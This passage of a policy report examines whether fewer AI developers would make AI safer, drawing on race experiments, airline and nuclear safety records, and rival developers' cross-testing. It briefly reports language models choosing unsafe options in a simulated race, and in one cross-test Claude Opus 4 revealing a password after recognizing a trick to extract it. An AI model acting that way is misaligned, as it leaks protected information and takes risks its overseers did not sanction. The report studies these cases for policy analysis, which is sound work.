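Two of the models also played 180 races with three, four or five players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rates were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as players were added. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of competition.

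GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, making unsafe choices 33 percent of the time when last and 20 percent when leading or tied for the lead. For GPT-5.4-nano, the difference was only three percentage points. The kind of executive a model was told to play had a much larger effect. Across the models tested this way, changing the description from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

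The language models may also not have understood the game well. When the researchers tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. These results are weak evidence about companies, whose managers know far more about their position and must answer to investors, employees and courts.

### What developers say they will do if rivals relax

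Some developers' safety policies allow the kind of copying seen in the human experiment. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It also says the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its own safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's.

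Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if its safeguards weren't ready for a more dangerous model. It rewrote this policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to delaying development when the risks are serious, but mainly if it has a significant lead.

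The number of rivals matters more for OpenAI's clause than for Anthropic's promise, because a single careless developer can trigger the clause. If each rival has an independent 10 percent chance per year of releasing a high-risk system without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 10 percent with one rival, 19 percent with two and 41 percent with five. Anthropic's promise depends on its lead over its closest rival, so driving out five distant followers wouldn't give it a significant lead if OpenAI were still a few weeks behind.

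These clauses describe what the companies may do, and either could be stricter or looser in practice. They also help, because a developer that says openly how it will respond gives rivals less reason to guess, and OpenAI's promise to announce any change would let outsiders object.

### When customers pay for safety

Competition can also make AI safer when customers can tell which products are safe and will pay for them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. An agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

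The agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from the others. Part of each agency's gain is its rivals' loss, as with the newcomers in Mankiw and Whinston's model, but here the effect increases spending on safety.

As a rough example, suppose the agencies' services are fairly close substitutes and doubling the safety training data halves the number of accidents. If the agencies pay for the extra training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that two agencies would each use about 15 percent more safety data than would maximize their joint profit, and five would each use about 53 percent more.

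Yet even in this model, each of the five would use about 17 percent less than each of the two. With more competitors, each agency sells less, so it has fewer accidents to prevent and less money to gain from preventing them.

The developer may spend too little on safety because its customers keep some of the benefit. It spends more when it has more customers, since one improvement serves them all, and when it can bargain for a larger share of the gains. Losing a rival would probably strengthen its bargaining position, but Tsoy doesn't test this because the main model has only one developer.

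The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, which customers have much less reason to pay to reduce. A travel agency that buys a more reliable chatbot has fewer angry customers. If it buys from a developer that is less likely to lose control of its AI, it pays the whole extra price but is still exposed to every other developer's mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It predicts that fierce competition will encourage spending to prevent many kinds of accidents, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it argues that frontier developers neglect research on catastrophic risks, and cites reports that they have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities.

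A tax that reduced the number of developers could therefore make a catastrophe less likely. It could also make everyday AI products less safe if customers had fewer alternatives after a bad experience.

### The number of rivals or the gap between them?

The size of the lead affects the leader's caution more than the number of competitors does. When teams know one another's skill, a developer's safety depends only on its lead over the nearest rival. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager find that a large enough advantage lets the leader stop competing on performance. The experiment with people weakly supports the same conclusion.

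But a larger gap isn't always safer. A small advantage can make both developers race harder, while full publication slows them down even though it leaves no gap between them. With either a very large lead or full publication, a little more speed can't change who wins. The danger is greatest when developers are close enough to overtake one another and each can keep what it gains.

Each additional developer also adds a place where an accident can start or a thief can steal a model. It might also release a dangerous system first, giving the others a reason to relax their precautions. A developer that is behind in the race still poses these risks.

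A flat fee would probably drive out followers and start-ups before it affected Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. That would leave fewer places where something could go wrong, but the three leaders would be about as close together as before and would still have most of their reasons to race.

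## Are profitable or sheltered companies safer in aviation and nuclear power?

Smaller American airlines had fewer accidents after profitable years, but large ones showed no clear pattern. There is little evidence that sheltering companies from competition makes them safer. After American airlines and nuclear plants lost much of that protection, their safety records mostly held steady or improved, though strict safety regulators still oversaw them.

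Profit and shelter from competition often go together, but they can affect safety differently. When a flat fee drives out one of three developers, the other two can earn much higher profits. If they then take more care, it could be because they have more money for safety or because they have one fewer rival to race.

### Airline profits and accidents

An airline that is short of money may put off maintenance or train its pilots less, and passengers may not notice for years. An airline close to bankruptcy also has less to lose from a crash. If it has $100 million in assets and $95 million in debt, a crash can cost its shareholders no more than $5 million, however many people die.

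Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for such effects among 35 large American passenger airlines, which had nearly 1,000 accidents from 1957 to 1986. Rose estimated how an airline's accident rate varied with its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and taxes. The estimates control for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in safety over time. They use the previous year's margin because a crash can reduce that year's profit.

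When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had about 7 percent fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. This estimate is only marginally statistically significant, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. The pattern therefore probably isn't just due to some airlines having managers who are good at both profit and safety.

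Rose also studied incidents, which are dangerous events that cause no death, serious injury or major damage. The table converts the estimates to show the effect of a margin that is 5 percentage points higher.

| Airline size | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% to 13% fewer | 19% to 34% fewer |
| Medium | 2% to 9% fewer, mostly not significant | 9% to 13% fewer |
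| Large | No clear effect | 4% to 7% more |

The incident data, unlike the accident data, can rule out that all three groups respond equally. But they depend on what airlines report, and a careful airline may report more of its mistakes. This might explain why large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable.

A later review, *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), suggests several reasons why profit may matter less for the safety of large airlines. They can borrow more easily in a bad year, the public knows more about their safety, and regulators may watch them more closely. This could also explain why earlier research found no link between profit and safety. Devra Golbe's 1986 study covered only 11 airlines, all large, over two four-year periods in the 1960s. It found slightly more accidents at more profitable airlines, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

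Debt can make an airline safer by paying for newer aircraft, but it can also make it less safe by leaving shareholders with little to lose from taking risks. *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) found that the first effect outweighed the second at financially healthy airlines, while the second was stronger at airlines in trouble.

Using more recent data on 133 American airlines, from 1990 to 2007, the management researcher Peter Madsen found that airlines were safest when profits were far above or far below their targets. Each 10 percent deviation from the target was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. One explanation is that managers just short of a target are the most tempted to cut safety spending. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that airlines in the worst financial trouble are the most dangerous.

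These studies give some support to the worry that a tax could make small companies less safe. Suppose a tax takes 2 percent of a small airline's revenue and the airline can't raise fares. Its margin would fall by 2 percentage points, and Rose's estimates imply that its accident rate would rise by 4 to 6 percent. If the tax also drove out some small airlines, the large ones would earn more, but Rose found no clear sign that higher profits make large airlines safer.

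### What happened after airline deregulation

Until 1978, the US government controlled air fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Congress then removed those controls over several years but left the safety rules in place. Deregulation is therefore a useful test of whether competition makes an industry less safe while its safety is still regulated.

Rose's 1991 review found no significant break in the long decline in accident rates. The risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Neglected maintenance should have raised the share of accidents caused by equipment failure, but Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn found that this share fell at established airlines. Their accidents that started with equipment failure fell by 71 percent, while their accidents of all kinds fell by 54 percent. Airlines did leave engines longer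 between visits to the repair shop, but the engines were no more likely to shut down.

Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, found a less reassuring pattern in data up to 1996. Deaths per passenger mile kept falling until a series of deadly crashes in the mid-1990s, but accidents per flight stopped falling around 1980 and stayed well above the extrapolated 1960–1978 trend.

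Savage thinks the main reason is that safety technology stopped improving, since airlines had already gained the benefits of jet engines and better air traffic control. Deregulation covered every airline at the same time, so there are no protected airlines to compare with, and a small harmful effect is hard to rule out.

Savage estimates that deregulation caused 9 to 12 additional aviation deaths a year, but saved 200 to 300 lives a year because more people flew instead of driving. Sheltering the airlines might therefore have made flying slightly safer but travel as a whole more dangerous.

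### Were new airlines more dangerous?

Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins studied 19 airlines that began flying jets after deregulation. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death per flight was about 14 times as high on these airlines as on established ones (1 in 870,000 versus 1 in 11.8 million).

But this comparison rests on just three crashes, and 16 of the 19 new airlines had none. Studies that count all accidents mostly find that new airlines did about as well as established ones. William Evans found that, other things equal, the new airlines' accident rate was only 44 percent of the established airlines' rate, perhaps because regulators watched the new airlines more closely.

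Inexperience may explain why the two measures give different results. Rose found that airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents, while experience made little difference to accidents overall. Oster and Zorn found that new airlines had almost four times as many pilot-error accidents per flight. A newcomer could therefore have a good record on minor accidents and still be more likely to have a disaster.

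Stricter rules can also offset the danger from inexperienced or poorly funded companies. In 1978, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened training, maintenance and equipment rules for small commuter airlines. These airlines' passenger death rate in 1979–85 was less than half the 1970–78 rate. But Savage attributes most of the longer-term improvement to larger aircraft with better engines, which commuter airlines bought as their traffic grew.

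### What a crash costs the company

Competition can reward safety only if careless companies lose customers or money. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that crashes cost airlines little compared with the harm they cause. They examined 62 fatal accidents with passengers aboard between 1962 and 1985. On average, the airline's market value fell by 1.5 percent over two days, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars. That would be $120,000 per death in a crash that killed 100 people.

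Passengers hardly reacted to crashes before deregulation. Afterward, an airline that had an accident lost bookings equal to an estimated 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, mostly within two months. This suggests that competition may have made it easier for customers to punish an unsafe airline, but the estimate is based on 13 accidents and is at best marginally significant.

Insurance covers most of the direct costs of a crash, but insurers then charge the airline more if it was at fault. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney estimated that the extra liability premiums over the next five years added up to about 90 percent of one year's premium. These increases work somewhat like a corrective tax, except that the airline starts paying them only after a fatal crash.

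Airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than their rivals. In a later chapter on airline economics, Savage argues that market failures give mainstream airlines little reason to offer different levels of safety. One difficulty is that passengers can easily compare fares but have almost no way to compare maintenance.

Aircraft makers have better-informed customers, yet crashes have usually cost them little too. Chalk (1987) estimated in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* that manufacturers lost an average of $21.3 million in market value after fatal crashes in which investigators suspected the aircraft itself. Chalk thinks market forces explain part of this loss. But Rose points out that the 1979 crash of a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in Chicago may account for much of the average. The company's value fell by about 10 percent in four days and by another 10 percent when the FAA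 grounded every DC-10, so investors may have feared the regulator more than a loss of reputation.

### Two aircraft makers and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that two companies are enough for a dangerous race, even when both have money to spend on safety. Since 1997, Boeing and Airbus have sold almost all of the world's large passenger jets. In December 2010, Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered the new Airbus in July 2011. Within weeks, Boeing decided to put new engines on its 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft.

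The new engines changed how the plane handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor. False readings from that sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in all.

Indonesia's transport safety committee listed nine contributing factors in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash. They included Boeing's reliance on one sensor, its mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react, and a replacement sensor that a repair shop had set up incorrectly. The Democratic majority of the US House transportation committee put more emphasis on commercial pressure in the committee's 2020 final report. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator, so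 it had a reason to play down MCAS.

The FAA had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees. The House committee found that some of these employees knew about safety concerns and didn't report them to the FAA. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the problem, but it let the planes keep flying.

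Boeing earned about $4 billion in 2011, when it launched the MAX, and more than $10 billion in 2018, so it was not short of money. Boeing's case fits the race models in which a leader's caution depends on how close its nearest rival is, not on how many rivals it has. Having only two makers also made it harder for airlines to punish Boeing, because Airbus already had years of orders waiting.

But one case can't show that a third aircraft maker would have helped. A third maker might have given airlines another choice or made Boeing hurry even more. A monopoly would have had no rival to catch up with, but regulators and airlines would have depended on it completely.

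### Nuclear plants after their sale to competitive operators

For decades, American utilities that owned nuclear plants could charge customers enough to cover their costs and earn a return. If a reactor broke down, they could usually charge customers for replacement power too. From the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that charged market prices for power.

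Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same period at reactors that utilities kept, to account for nationwide trends. Safety improved after the sales. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reports fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation exposure for workers. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

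The reactors also produced more electricity. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that operating performance rose by 10 percent, mainly because shutdowns were shorter. In the working paper, they valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year.

Hausman's explanation is that safer operation was also more profitable once owners sold power at market prices. The extra output came to more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and each kilowatt-hour was worth about 6 cents. At that price, the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $1.5 million in revenue for every day it is shut down. Nuclear fuel is cheap, so most of that would have been profit. A malfunction that closes the reactor for a month therefore costs its owner about $45 million. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is more than an airline typically lost in market value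 after a fatal crash.

A replication weakens the claim that safety improved. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods in this line of research and looked at emergency shutdowns. The effect of the sales became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman answered their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). Lei and Tsai did not find that safety declined, so even if they are right, the fear that competition would make the plants more dangerous still lacks support.

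*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) cites research that found broadly similar performance gains from electricity reforms in other countries. In Indian states that moved coal plants from integrated public utilities into separate companies, for example, forced outages at those plants fell by 25 percent. But the state still owned the new companies, and fewer outages at coal plants are weak evidence about nuclear safety.

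The American reforms also exposed reactors to market prices, brought in new managers and concentrated ownership, all at the same time. Most companies had owned one or two reactors, but by 2012 the three largest controlled a third of the country's nuclear capacity. Hausman's comparison therefore can't show whether competition alone made a difference, or whether large specialist owners would have done as well under the old rules.

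Nuclear plants also competed differently from AI developers. A nuclear plant is so cheap to run that its owner wants to sell all the power it can make, and the owner gains little from a new design that beats a rival's. Preventing a breakdown gives the owner more electricity to sell, whereas an AI developer that spends an extra month on testing risks losing customers to a better model.

### How nuclear operators police one another

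American nuclear companies inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they set up in 1979, months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but company leaders learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

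An accident at one nuclear plant can harm every company that runs one. The political scientist Joseph Rees called these companies hostages of each other in a 1994 book of that name. According to Rothwell (1992), in *Can Nuclear Power Compete?*, licensing of new plants slowed across the United States after the accident at Three Mile Island and an earlier fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, Germany permanently shut eight reactors.

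The law also makes operators share the cost of an accident. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) puts the coverage that the Price-Anderson Act then required at about $660 million, of which private insurance provided $160 million. After a large accident at any plant, the owners of all the roughly 100 reactors would have had to pay up to $5 million per reactor toward the rest. The act also limited their total liability, so the public would have borne most of the cost of a catastrophe.

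Airlines have less reason to police one another, because a crash usually doesn't hurt the rest of the industry. In Borenstein and Zimmerman's data, the eight deadliest accidents may even have raised demand for other airlines by about 1 percent for a month.

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) found that unplanned shutdowns became less likely at American reactors after Three Mile Island. INPO may have contributed, but the government tightened its rules at the same time, so it is hard to say how much.

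INPO also worked better when a regulator backed it. It had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then condemned the owner's management, and the company's chairman and president left in 1988. The other companies had seen the problem but could not shut the plant themselves.

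When INPO began, most of its members were utilities that each served their own region, so they didn't lose customers by sharing safety lessons. INPO kept working after half the reactors entered competitive markets, which shows that companies can inspect each other despite some competition. But the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, expected oil companies to worry more about revealing secrets to rivals. AI developers probably would too, since a safety inspector may have to see the training methods that give a company its lead.

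### What carries over to AI

Airlines and nuclear plants face close competition or strong profit motives, but they operate under a system that detects problems and can stop a dangerous company from operating, while AI has only parts of such a system.

| | Airlines and nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | Companies need a license, which regulators can suspend | Developers generally need no license to train a model |
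| Accident record | Decades of accidents and near misses | No catastrophe to learn from, and incomplete reports of near misses |
| Causes of failure | Mostly familiar, such as engine trouble or loss of cooling | Partly unknown, and they may change with each model |
| Insurance | Covers most direct costs of a crash, and some of the cost of a nuclear accident | No general requirement to insure against catastrophe |
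| Who is harmed | The airline's own passengers, or people near a nuclear plant | Potentially anyone, mostly people who are not customers |

Hausman's result depends heavily on the regulator's power to shut down an unsafe plant. A similar power over AI could make safety more profitable. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of about $185 million a day, a one-week suspension after a serious safety failure would cost the company about $1.3 billion in revenue. A more successful company would have more to lose. But a suspension deters only failures that a regulator can discover, and these are harder to discover when a developer uses a model only in-house. A suspension is also useless against a model that has already escaped.

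A good everyday safety record may also be a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Hausman assumes that nuclear plants with more small failures have a higher risk of disaster, but nobody can measure that risk directly. The assumption might be wrong, since new airlines' overall accident rates looked normal while their fatal crash rates looked much worse. An AI developer could likewise have fewer chatbot errors than its rivals and still be more likely to lose control of a powerful model.

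Statistics will not soon settle whether profitable or sheltered companies are safer. Even with nearly 1,000 airline accidents, Rose couldn't show clearly that profit affected large and small airlines' accident rates differently. Early nuclear regulators had no accidents to learn from. A *Book Review* of the history *Safe Enough?* describes how the Atomic Energy Commission instead imagined the worst realistic reactor accident and made designers prove that the plant could withstand it. AI regulators could ask for similar proof, although the ways a model might fail are much harder to list than the ways a reactor might overheat.

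The link between profit and safety at small airlines probably applies best to AI developers that are struggling to raise money. The three leading developers look more like large airlines. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, but investors and suppliers still gave it enormous sums, so somewhat lower profits would not necessarily force it to cut safety work, and extra profit from having one fewer rival would not necessarily lead it to do more.

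A tax could be most dangerous just before a company leaves the market. Hausman warns that the good safety record of competitive nuclear plants may not hold for a plant about to close, because its owner no longer expects profits and may skip repairs. A developer that can't afford next year's flat fee would have a similar reason to neglect the security of a model it already has, or to gamble on releasing a new one early.

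## Does concentration weaken outside scrutiny of AI developers?

Concentration probably weakens outside scrutiny of AI developers, but how much depends on which developers leave the market. The leading developers can test one another's models, and each gives customers, staff and governments an alternative to the others. A flat fee would probably drive out newer developers first, and they tend to publish less about safety.

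### How rivals test one another

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) described the exchange as the first of its kind. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic and OpenAI each found faults in the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). In one test, Claude Opus 4 recognized an attempt to trick it into revealing a password, reasoned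 that it should not fall for the trick, and then revealed the password while explaining its reasoning.

The exchange had limits. It covered only released models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out. OpenAI also wrote that Anthropic's criticisms generally matched its own research priorities, so the tests may have mostly confirmed problems OpenAI already knew about. Either company could also withdraw. Anthropic soon revoked OpenAI's special access after a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

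Efforts to stop distillation could make such tests harder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information to detect it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). A safety test may look much like distillation, because both can involve sending a model thousands of prompts and recording the answers.

Rivals also have little reason to expose a fault they share, because the criticism would apply to them too. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine developers, found that none had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm.

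Independent testers can provide some of the scrutiny that rivals otherwise would. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and OpenAI's methods for testing its open-weight model gpt-oss. Such reviews usually require the developer's cooperation. If only one frontier developer were left, a tester that offended it and lost access would have no other frontier models to test.

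### Customers and staff with somewhere to go

A customer who distrusts one leading developer can currently switch to another without losing much. In November 2026, Anthropic overtook Google at the top of the Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that in September the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading closed model, at 60 percent of the price. But customers can leave just as easily over price, or because a model refuses too many requests.

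A dispute between Anthropic and the US military shows how a choice of suppliers can work against safety. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Other developers were seeking military work, and xAI offered its AI "without ideological constraints." If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its refusal would have constrained the Pentagon more, but a private company would then have been deciding what the military could do.

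Staff who object to a developer's safety practices also need somewhere else to work. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and starting a rival let them keep working on large models. If there were only one frontier developer, a safety researcher who resigned in protest would probably have to give up frontier work.

Staff who stay need protection when they raise concerns. Of the nine developers in the *AI Safety Index*, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The index's panel criticized Meta for enforcing an agreement not to disparage the company. Former employees remain bound by such agreements even if they have more employers to choose from.

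### What comparison gives a regulator

Suppose the only frontier developer tells a regulator that outside testing would delay its next model by six months. The regulator can't easily check that claim. If a second developer completes similar tests in six weeks, the regulator can ask why the first one needs so long. A third developer would help show which of the two is unusual, but a tenth would add little.

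One developer's openness can also reveal what others leave out. OpenAI was the only company in the *AI Safety Index* to disclose how the outside testing of a model related to its internal use. It acknowledged that outsiders finished testing only after OpenAI's staff had been using the model widely. This reflects badly on OpenAI, but regulators can now ask the other eight companies whether they did the same.

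Some American states now require AI developers to make disclosures that the states can compare. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make the largest frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Illinois will soon also require independent audits.

Comparing companies with each other is less useful when they lower their standards together. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their AI became too dangerous. A regulator that judged each company only against the other three would see nothing unusual.

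### Governments that depend on their suppliers

A government can more easily punish a supplier it can replace. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. They cite two legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less transparent and accountable than ordinary rules.

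The government was therefore willing to restrict leading developers even though there were only a few. Suspending a developer would be much harder if hospitals, tax offices and the military all ran on its AI, because the government would be cutting off its own services. That dependence could give the company a lot of bargaining power. The company might also have more access to senior politicians, adding to the lobbying advantages large developers already have.

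Having several AI developers doesn't remove this dependence if they all rent from the same few cloud companies. Tom Wheeler, a former telecommunications regulator, warned in Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) that three companies control two-thirds of AI computing.

### The same flaw in many places

When many organizations use the same model, one hidden flaw can affect them all at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and each model has a 2 percent chance per year of a serious flaw.

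| | One model for all hospitals | Five models, 200 hospitals each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one model fails | 2% | 9.6% |
| Hospitals affected by one failure | 1,000 | 200 |
| Average number affected per year | 20 | 20 |

With five models, failures are more common but smaller, and the average number of affected hospitals stays the same. The smaller failures are probably easier to survive, because 800 other hospitals can take patients and the affected hospitals can switch to a working model.

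This assumes the five models fail independently. They may share flaws if their developers use similar data and methods, or if one developer distilled its model from another's. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic gives some evidence that flaws differ. OpenAI replayed conversations its testers had designed to make its own models break their instructions, and both Claude models resisted them better than o3 did.

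### Control by a small group

Concentration could also leave a few executives and directors in charge of extremely capable AI. According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), nine of the eleven directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, also sit on the company's board. The foundation's directors are meant to put its mission ahead of profit, but most also have duties to the company's investors.

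Internal checks at other leading developers are unclear too. The *AI Safety Index* panel noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and that it isn't clear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Rivals limit what any one developer can do with its AI. If a single company were well ahead, its leaders could use its best models to gain money or political influence while outsiders had nothing comparable. Additional developers make a monopoly of power less likely, but they don't reduce every kind of misuse, because each of them could also misuse powerful AI.

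### How an AI bust could enlarge the dominant companies

A collapse in AI investment could concentrate the market much faster than a tax. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like past railroad busts could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railroads consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

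In AI, the buyers would probably be companies with other large businesses. If investors stopped funding a developer that owed billions for computing, a company like Google or Microsoft could hire its staff and take over its chips. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the large technology companies can bear short-term losses and still gain in the long run.

A bust would strain the buyers too. West (2026) told a US Senate committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centers. Morgan Stanley projected that large technology companies would spend almost $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash.

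A bust could weaken outside scrutiny more than a flat fee would. The fee would mostly threaten small developers behind the leaders, while a bust could remove Anthropic or OpenAI, which depend on outside money and have tested each other's models. Developers could also face both at once, and the fee would be hardest to pay in a bad year because it doesn't fall with revenue.

Antitrust cases might come too late to stop the takeovers. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact can't keep up with technology markets. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes turning abandoned data centers into a public cloud, which could give researchers and new developers computing power that no dominant company controls. Anyone who had downloaded open-weight models could also keep using them after their developers went bankrupt.

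### The case for a few large companies

A few large developers may be easier to inspect than many small ones. A regulator with 60 inspectors could assign 20 to each of three developers, but only five to each of twelve. Inspectors who spend years at the same company also learn where to look for problems, but they may grow too close to the company. The Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX on the government's behalf had this problem from the start.

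A large company also has more to lose, just as a healthy airline has more to lose from a crash than one close to bankruptcy. Meta faced a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety, which a start-up with $20 million could not pay. A large company can more easily afford fixed costs such as safety researchers and security. If a few developers caused most of the danger, accepting less competition might make sense in exchange for companies that can afford precautions and pay for the damage they cause.

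Going public requires a company to disclose things it could keep secret while private. Anthropic's filing to go public, for example, revealed the size of its computing commitments. But the disclosure rules protect investors, who can lose no more than the value of their shares, however many other people a disaster harms. A company can therefore describe the risk to its investors accurately and still say little about the risk to the public.

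### What the two safety and transparency indexes show

Two indexes give some evidence on whether large, established developers are more open. The *AI Safety Index* scores safety practices from 0 to 4.3. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checks whether companies disclose 100 kinds of information about how they build, test and distribute their models.

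| Company | Safety score, July 2025 | Safety score and grade, July 2026 | Transparency, 2024 | Transparency, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 (C+) | 51 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 (C) | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 1.76 | 2.01 (C) | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 (D+) | 60 | 31 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 (D−) | – | – |
| Alibaba | – | 0.87 (D−) | – | 26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 (F) | – | 14 |
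| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 (F) | – | 32 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) | 55 | 18 |

The 2025 safety scores come from an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

The three frontier developers have the best safety scores, and the three companies that got failing grades in 2026 were all founded in 2023. This supports the view that established developers take more care, or at least document it better. But money doesn't explain the pattern, because Meta and Alibaba are enormous and still scored badly. Even the leaders scored poorly on preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F.

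In the transparency index, by contrast, the top three companies were IBM with 95, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. None of them is a frontier developer, and Writer and AI21 Labs are fairly small. All three mainly serve businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Publicly traded companies aren't reliably open either, with scores ranging from 26 to 95.

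Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from new and stricter questions, but companies also cooperated less. Only 30 percent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computing and energy it used for training, which it had disclosed the year before.

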